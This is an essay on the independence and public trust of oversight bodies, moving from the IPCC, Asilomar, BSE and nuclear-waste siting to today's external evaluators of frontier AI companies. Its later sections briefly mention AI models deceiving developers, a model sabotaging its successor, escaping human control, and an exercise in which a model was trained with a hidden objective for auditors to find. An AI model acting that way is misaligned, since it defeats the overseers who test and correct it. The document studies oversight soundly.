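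Under these rules, the current leaders of the relevant working group can agree at the start that a complaint needs no action, and the IPCC then informs the person who made it and closes the case. Outsiders can read the corrections, but the IPCC keeps the log of complaints on a protected website, so they can't count the rejected complaints or judge whether the IPCC was right to reject them.

The InterAcademy Council had also found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. People had criticized Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies, though the committee did not investigate whether the criticism was justified. Under the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), leaders, authors and editors must declare relevant jobs, investments and sources of research money. The policy distinguishes a conflict, where someone stands to gain from what a report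 concludes, from a bias, which is a strong opinion. The IPCC generally excludes people with conflicts it can't resolve, and balances biases by choosing authors who disagree.

The IPCC keeps its conflict-of-interest declarations confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. It discloses a conflict publicly only when it lets the person stay because nobody else could make the same contribution. This protects the privacy of unpaid volunteers, but anyone who suspects that authors profit from their conclusions has to trust the officials who read the forms.

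### Trust in climate science after the reforms

Few people noticed the error, so correcting the procedure could hardly have changed many minds. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, describes a June 2010 survey in which one in four Americans remembered hearing about mistakes in the IPCC's report. Of those, 81% could recall no details, so only about one American in twenty knew anything specific. The share of Americans with at least moderate trust in what scientists say about the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020.

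That steady average hides a difference between political groups. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that belief in climate change and trust in scientists had both fallen significantly. Their earlier working paper found that the loss of trust was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. The Stanford figures include no reading from just before or after the scandal, so they could have missed a temporary fall.

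The parties have stayed far apart since. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* reports that in March 2026, 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said human activity was causing climate change. The gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. Pew's wider research on science, quoted in IFLScience's *Americans Divided Over Belief That US Science Is Losing Ground*, found that the gap in trust in scientists is also much larger than before the COVID-19 pandemic, because Republicans have lost confidence while Democrats have hardly changed.

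This doesn't prove that the IPCC's reforms were useless. Nobody knows what opinion would have been without them, and they may have helped most with governments and scientists, whom these polls don't cover. But people who take their view of climate change from a party leader are unlikely to read a published correction. Openness can even help opponents, who can misrepresent the change whenever scientists revise their assumptions in public. In December 2026 President Trump claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, found that this had not happened and that he was probably distorting an updated set of emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed.

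### Scientists set their own rules at Asilomar

Geneticists faced public suspicion before anyone had shown that their work did harm. By the early 1970s they could join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments until they knew more. About 140 scientists then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for experiments judged riskier, and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

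The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set out four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 for the safest work to P4 for the most hazardous.

Asilomar is good evidence that the scientists were sincere. They delayed work that could have made their careers, though no law or accident forced them to. But most of the people who wrote the limits wanted to do the experiments themselves. They also limited the discussion to laboratory safety and set aside questions such as biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Journalists attended and reported the arguments, but the public had no say in the decisions.

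### The Cambridge review board

Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon tested whether the neighbours would accept rules written by scientists. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the plan, including George Wald, a Nobel laureate, and his wife, Ruth Hubbard. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university, warned, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (quoted in Time's *Doomsday*). Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by a group of left-wing scientists, describes two hearings in June and July 1976 before overflowing audiences. At the second, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up a board to examine the risk.

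The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents with no stake in the research as its members. He explained why in a letter to the council that August, published by the City of Cambridge (1976). If he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, he expected the first two groups to spend their time trying to win over the third. He also decided against appointing only scientists, because the dispute had begun among them and he doubted he could find any who hadn't already made up their minds. The members he chose included a nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a specialist in infectious diseases and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. Most were not scientists, but they were not a random sample of the city.

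Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. The board could hire consultants, obtain reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and ask for laboratory plans. Over several months, its members spent more than 100 hours hearing evidence and deliberating. They visited laboratories, questioned scientists on both sides, and held a trial-style debate in which supporters and opponents of the research could challenge each other directly. This meant that members did not have to find the weaknesses in an expert's argument themselves, because another expert would point them out.

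In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with additional safeguards. The council passed this into law in February, over Vellucci's opposition. Time called the new standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones. According to the National Library of Medicine, the universities had to put laboratory technicians on their safety committees and give workers specific safety training. Cambridge also created a permanent committee to oversee the work. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977) reports that Hayes, who had chaired the original board, advised the new committee to inspect laboratories and sometimes attend the universities' safety meetings.

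The board could only advise, but the council could legislate and had already shown that it might stop the research. This gave the universities a strong reason to cooperate, which they might not have had in an ordinary public consultation. The process seems to have worked. The council had narrowly voted for a halt, but seven months later it accepted the experiments, and the biotechnology companies that later settled in Cambridge at least knew what rules they would face. Those companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance only partly explains why they came.

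There seem to be no polls on whether residents trusted the scientists more afterwards. Scientists also had an easy reason to admire the board, because it let the experiments go ahead. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated, so nobody learned how Harvard would have treated a group of residents who refused to allow them. Still, a board of people who had no wish to do the experiments themselves reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, and critics couldn't dismiss its decision as self-interested.

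### Reassurance about British beef

The British government chose reassurance over openness when cattle began dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in the 1980s, and ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human disease, variant CJD, destroys the brain and has killed 178 people in Britain.

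Lord Phillips, a judge, led a public inquiry that reported in October 2000. It cost £27 million, filled 16 volumes and put witness statements and transcripts online, as the London Review of Books noted. Readers could compare Phillips's conclusions with what officials had told him. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, he found that the government had not lied, but had thought the risk to people was remote and was preoccupied with preventing alarm. But Hansard (2001), the record of debates in Parliament, includes a summary of his evidence that ministers had known since February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a link with human health. They did not tell the public. Phillips concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and left people feeling betrayed, according to the Health Foundation's summary.

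The ministers had some reason to reassure the public, since exaggerated fear could have ruined farmers and for years nobody had evidence of a human case. But they presented their conclusion without saying how uncertain it was. When it proved wrong, people could not tell whether the ministers had lied or made an honest mistake, and they had reason to discount the next official reassurance as well.

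Part of the problem was that one ministry both promoted farming and protected consumers. In April 2000 a new Food Standards Agency took over food safety, with a legal power to publish its advice to ministers. Its board debates and decides in public. Its first chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised after the Phillips report that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", as Just Food reported. People who watch a board meeting can hear the arguments and read the papers, which they couldn't do in the 1980s. But they can't vote or be sure that the members haven't settled the matter beforehand.

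Britain had banned the sale of meat from most cattle over 30 months old because older animals were more likely to carry BSE. In 2003 the agency's board recommended replacing the ban with tests for the disease, and said openly that a very small risk would remain. The government made the change in November 2005, and there was far less alarm than in 1996. This may mean that the agency's openness had won people's trust, but BSE had also become rare by then and was no longer a leading news story.

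The agency's own surveys since 2020 have generally found that about 70% or more of people who know something about it trust it to do its job. These figures leave out many people who know nothing about the agency, and no earlier figures are comparable. Parliament separated food safety from farming at the same time as it opened up decisions, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to trust.

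### How disclosing a conflict can backfire

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on advisers' conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure costs little, leaves the adviser in place, and seems to let the audience make up its own mind.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps. Students guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another student who could look closely. The researchers paid guessers for accuracy but paid some advisers more when the guess was high. They told the guessers about this arrangement in one version of the experiment but not in another.

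| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3.35. But disclosure also led the advisers to exaggerate by another $4, so the guesses ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel free to do so because they have given fair warning.

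An adviser in a laboratory has no reputation to lose and will never meet the guesser again, so the effect could be weaker elsewhere. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments disagree, but argue that disclosure tends to work best in those that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or scientist with a conflict of interest usually believes what they say, and the audience can't easily tell how much to discount their advice.

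*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments in which it helped to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. People can then check the biased advice against the unbiased advice, whereas disclosure alone only gives them a reason to be suspicious. These results also make the secrecy of the IPCC's declaration forms look less serious, because if the IPCC removes an author who stands to profit, readers don't have to guess how far to discount that author's work.

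### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The ministers who reassured the public about beef feared that people couldn't cope with uncertainty. Many scientists similarly fear that people will see an admission of doubt as incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

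In the first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

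| | Estimate only | With a numerical range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made participants see the number as less certain, but did not significantly reduce their trust in it or in the writers. The vague sentence reduced trust in both, though the effect on trust in the writers disappeared when van der Bles and colleagues repeated the experiment. People reacted similarly to the range whether the subject was tigers or climate change. Their existing opinions affected how far they believed the number, but not how they responded to the uncertainty around it.

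A larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people, gave similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* that giving a range with a number might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

These results suggest that officials can be precise about what they don't know without losing much credibility. But the range didn't raise trust either, so the results give no reason to think candour will win over people who are already hostile. Most of the texts also concerned measurements of the present, whereas officials in the BSE crisis had to describe a small chance of a terrible disease. That is harder to express as a range and much more frightening than an error in the unemployment figures.

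The IPCC had relied heavily on words to express probability. It defined "very likely" as above 90%, but the InterAcademy Council noted that readers interpret such phrases differently. The council also found that some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute easily. Critics can at least compare a numerical range with the outcome.

### Nuclear waste and the power to refuse

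Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so people who live near a planned repository have to rely on calculations that no one alive will see fully tested. In the early 1980s, protesters in several parts of Sweden blocked drilling by SKB, the waste company owned by the nuclear industry. SKB changed its approach, and in 1992 it invited every Swedish municipality to volunteer for a study and said it would not go where it was unwelcome. Swedish law also gave municipalities a veto, which the government could override only in exceptional circumstances.

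Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, let SKB study their areas, then voted in referendums in 1995 and 1997 against going further, and SKB left both. Respecting those votes probably did a lot for SKB's credibility, because it showed other towns that agreeing to a study did not commit them to a repository. Eventually two municipalities, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, were competing for the project. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009, the municipal council approved the plan in 2020, and construction began in 2025.

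The Swedes could also check SKB's work. Municipalities used money from a national waste fund to hire their own advisers, and environmental groups received public money too. Some researchers argued that SKB's copper canisters might corrode faster than it had calculated. An environmental court took the objection seriously, and in 2018 it advised the government not to approve the project without more evidence. SKB had to supply further analysis, and the government approved the project in 2022. Some critics were still not satisfied, but they had delayed a multibillion-kronor project with a technical argument.

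Finland gave municipalities an absolute veto over nuclear facilities in 1987. Posiva, the company responsible for disposing of spent nuclear fuel, studied four candidate areas in detail and applied to build a repository in Eurajoki. The local council agreed by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and Parliament ratified the decision by 159 votes to 3 the following year. Posiva has since dug the repository into the bedrock there.

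The United States held hearings and published a great deal of research, but left Nevada with much less power. A 1982 law called for a comparison of several sites for a nuclear waste repository. Five years later Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, in a measure Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada bill". The governor could object, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override him. Governor Kenny Guinn objected in April 2002, and Congress overrode him by July.

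Nevada kept fighting the project in the courts and in Washington, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader. The Obama administration stopped the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion. Staff at the nuclear regulator later concluded that the design could meet most of the safety requirements, though the government still lacked rights to some of the land and water. Good technical work did not make up for a choice of site that Nevadans considered unfair. They may also have been right to see the hearings as consultation on a decision that Congress had already made.

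These countries differ in more than the veto. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, and many residents worked in the industry and were used to its risks, while Nevada had no nuclear power stations and had endured decades of nuclear weapons tests. The Swedish industry also promised the two finalists up to 2 billion kronor in local investment, with three quarters for the one it did not choose. This compensated the loser, but critics could call it a payment for consent. A municipal veto also gives no say to neighbouring towns or to people who will live in the area in 10,000 years.

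A community can accept a nuclear waste repository even when it has no right to veto it. In 1999 the US government opened one for waste from its nuclear weapons programme near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where local leaders had wanted the jobs. Communities that do have a veto may use it. In January 2013 Cumbria County Council in north-west England voted to leave the search for a British site, although two borough councils in the area wanted to continue. The government had promised to respect a refusal, so it had to start looking again.

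## How independent are today's AI oversight bodies?

AI companies let outside evaluators see far more of their work than they did a year ago, but the companies mostly set the terms of that access and can withdraw it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also depend on companies' cooperation. The European Commission is the main Western body that can compel a frontier AI company to open its models to inspection, and it has had that power only since August 2026.

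METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates what AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts. The table compares these five bodies and the Commission on seven points.

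| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | British and American institutes | European Commission | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The UN |
| Who appoints? | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | Ministers and officials | EU governments and Parliament | UN General Assembly |
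| What access is guaranteed? | Employee-like, by agreement | Selected models and records, by agreement | None in law | Documents and models, by law | None |
| Who can edit or delay reports? | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions | The government | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The panel |
| What power follows a bad finding? | None | None | None of their own | Fines, restrictions, recall | None |
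| How do they handle conflicts? | No money from AI companies | OpenAI screens staff | Civil service rules | EU staff rules | Members declare interests |
| Does the public have a voice? | No | No | Only through elections | Through consultations | Only through governments |

### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish their own conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants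 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, though, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But American bank examiners have a legal right to be there, which the bank can't revoke, and their agency can order the bank to change. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it isn't, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

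Even a narrow right to redact can remove most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that might speed up other developers. That is a good reason if the danger is real, but readers can't tell whether a redaction also spared Anthropic some embarrassment. They also can't check METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR thought could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

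METR published a less welcome finding the same day in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is a mild disagreement, and nobody knows what would happen if METR found something that could stop a launch. In May, METR (2026) had posted its original review of an earlier Anthropic report alongside the updated review so that readers could compare them.

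Companies may have redacted more as they granted more access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except in cases it pointed out. However, the November study was about research methods, which competitors would find more useful, and this could explain the difference in redactions.

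### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, were narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

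The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. He welcomed the choice of all four evaluators, but thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise.

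Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member, decides on requests for more access, and receives the report before publication, when it may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce has editorial control and can tell readers which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

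The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model that never goes on sale could also sabotage its successor. The restriction therefore keeps the public from learning about some of the models that most worry people inside the companies.

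Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo has independent evidence. This keeps careless remarks from being reported as fact, but it also means that Apollo can't publish a worried employee's warning on their word alone. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The agreement also bars OpenAI from redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may protest if that happens.

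OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Security researchers commonly give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, so a delay isn't necessarily censorship. Delays would be harder to defend if a company could use them to postpone a bad report until after a product launch.

None of the four evaluators can make OpenAI act on their findings, but the Safety and Security Committee can. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. The group found this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee intervened, and it questioned the committee's independence after the Hugging Face break-in.

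Publicity alone can change a company's behaviour. When METR tested OpenAI's system for watching its own AI agents, it found that nobody was monitoring the reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its strongest models. That fix cost much less than cancelling a model would, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a more expensive recommendation.

### Evaluators' money and personal ties

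METR has the strictest published rule about money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half its funding. Anthropic's share sale has made the stricter rule more important.

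METR still depends on the companies for free use of their models. It describes this free use as significant, and a company that disliked a report could end it. METR also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office. Most of the rest comes from private donors, including several foundations interested in AI risk. Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest donor, may not be one of them, since METR's partial list of supporters doesn't name it. But people who accept the elite network claim will probably recognize the names that are listed.

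Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to test its newest models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it is judging a company that is both its customer and its supplier. Anthropic admitted that the money should instead come from a pooled fund or a government, but said neither source existed yet.

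Refusing money doesn't remove personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair, but far fewer people can examine a frontier model than can audit accounts, and the people who can examine one tend to know one another. Readers can take the disclosed ties into account, but the experiments with coin jars suggest they may not know how far to discount a report, so an evaluator with no such ties would be better.

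### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Taxpayers fund it, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. On the day the name changed, the department announced that it would explore with Anthropic how public services could use AI. The agriculture ministry had a similar double role during the BSE crisis.

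Britain's AI safety institute has no legal right to examine a model before release. At the summit where the government launched the institute, several companies promised it early access to their models, but Politico reported five months later that most had not yet provided any. Cooperation then improved. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and one of Anthropic's Claude models before release, and published the results. Companies have good reason to cooperate, because the institutes employ experts and have classified knowledge of weapons that the companies lack. But the companies could still withdraw access if an institute became too troublesome.

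CAISI is more exposed to politics. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping "Safety", and told it to be industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign rules. Its director has no fixed term, whereas Congress gave fixed terms to members of the National Transportation Safety Board. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the centre was getting another director, Chris Fall. Any CAISI expert who found that a model threatened human survival would be working for a president who has called that danger a hoax.

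CAISI can't block a model. The US government has the power to intervene by other means, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, but no public procedure ties its decisions to an evaluator's findings. Companies can therefore suspect favouritism when it intervenes, as can the public when it doesn't.

Staff often move between these institutes and the companies. Paul Christiano has worked for both OpenAI and the American institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the British institute, and now leads Resolution. Governments would struggle to understand frontier models without such people. But an official who may later want a job at a company has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody mentions the job.

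The institutes also cooperate through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union founded in November 2024. Under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it concentrates on the science of evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Shared methods make it harder for a company to choose whichever test makes its model look best, but the network has no power to inspect anyone.

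### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, ask for source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

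A separate panel of scientists, who must be independent of the companies, can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An alert can justify an inspection, so people outside the Commission can prompt an investigation, though the Commission still decides what to do.

The law is much less clear about models that companies use only internally, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Commission's reach. Europe's legal powers might then have the same gap as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI.

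The European Commission has also been slow to define independence. A code of practice under the Act calls for external evaluators in some cases and for them to have "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify how much. In June 2026, weeks before its new powers began, the Commission asked experts what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have (*Call for participants*, 2026). The Commission has its own reasons to be lenient with companies, since European governments want AI investment and American governments dislike European fines.

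### International science panels

The International AI Safety Report summarises published research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. After the 2023 summit, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and the government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They were advised by a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Company staff could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say.

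The writers therefore have more freedom than those at the IPCC, whose summaries need governments' approval. But governments are less committed to the findings, because they haven't formally agreed to them. The report makes no policy recommendations. It also relies mainly on published evidence, so it can't settle a dispute about an unreleased model. Bengio's campaigning on AI risk gives suspicious readers an easy reason to distrust the report, even though it describes disagreements among experts.

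The UN panel has wider political backing. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They report each year to a meeting of governments but do not prescribe policy. These rules make it hard for one company or country to dominate the panel, but the panel has no right to inspect any company.

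Ordinary people have almost no part in this oversight. The Commission invited experts to its workshop, and the companies chose other specialists to evaluate them. No AI body resembles the residents' board that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge. A similar board could examine a proposed AI test or a company's reasons for releasing a model, as long as the test or release had to wait for the board's answer.

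### Proposals for stronger independence

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a pooled fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Leading developers would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would choose, pay and rotate the evaluators so that none depends on a single company. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from consulting for it.

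Cost is a weak objection to this plan. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves an average of at least $200 million a year from each company, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggested. Who controls the fund is a harder problem. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to help start it, but the group's member companies share an interest in lenient evaluators, and its guidance supports outside assessment only "where appropriate". A fund that one industry pays for and runs could come to resemble the tobacco companies' research council. The Health Effects Institute avoided this by balancing industry against the EPA, so an AI fund would probably need compulsory fees and board members with an opposing interest.

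Pollution auditing offers good evidence for assigning evaluators and paying them centrally. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and re-tested some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Re-testing a chimney's emissions is also much easier than checking a judgement about whether an AI system might deceive people.

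*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a larger proposal with dozens of contributors, calls for private auditors to examine whole companies, including their unreleased models, information security and how managers make safety decisions. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work under the plan.

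The plan ranks audits on four levels. Today's best practice reaches only the first, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. So even if a law gave evaluators complete access tomorrow, a company could still mislead them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to supervise the auditors, with the power to remove their accreditation. It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. That board has also had trouble with staff moving to the firms it inspects. KPMG hired some of its employees and used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. A supervisor with power evidently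 gives companies a stronger reason to cheat, so it needs strict rules on leaks and on its staff taking jobs with those companies.

A legal right of access would prevent companies from shutting oversight bodies out by withdrawing their invitations, but it wouldn't guarantee that those bodies would challenge the companies. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a professor at Columbia, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up, even though they had legal authority and many worked inside the banks.

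Companies can also reasonably object that more visitors means more chances to steal a model, and that officials could misuse what they learn. A government feuding with one developer might inspect it more often than the rest. Private evaluators working under a public legal mandate would reduce this danger, especially if they followed preset rules about whom to inspect and when.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. She pointed out that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outside scientists need to see the evidence to judge both the company and its evaluator. She also wants companies to learn from one another's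 safety methods. Anthropic's redactions are meant to keep competitors from learning ways to speed up research, so they conflict with that goal only where the same facts would also help competitors with safety. A third party could decide which facts those are, which would at least stop companies from judging their own redactions.

### Which features would win public trust?

Nobody seems to have tested which features make people trust an AI overseer. Surveys have compared public trust in companies, universities and governments, but those categories don't distinguish a university institute funded by Anthropic from one funded by Parliament.

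Researchers could use a standard survey experiment to find out which features of an overseer affect people's trust in it. They would describe two imaginary overseers, randomly vary who funds each one, who appoints it, what it can inspect and whether it can stop a model, and ask respondents which they trust more. With many such choices, they could estimate the effect of each feature. They could also check whether people who distrust AI companies care about different features from people who distrust the government.

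People may trust features that do little to make an overseer effective, so researchers also need a second kind of test. They could plant a known fault in a model and see which evaluators find it. Anthropic ran a small exercise like this in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams discovered it. To test independence as well, researchers would have to vary who paid the teams and see whether that changed the teams' reports.
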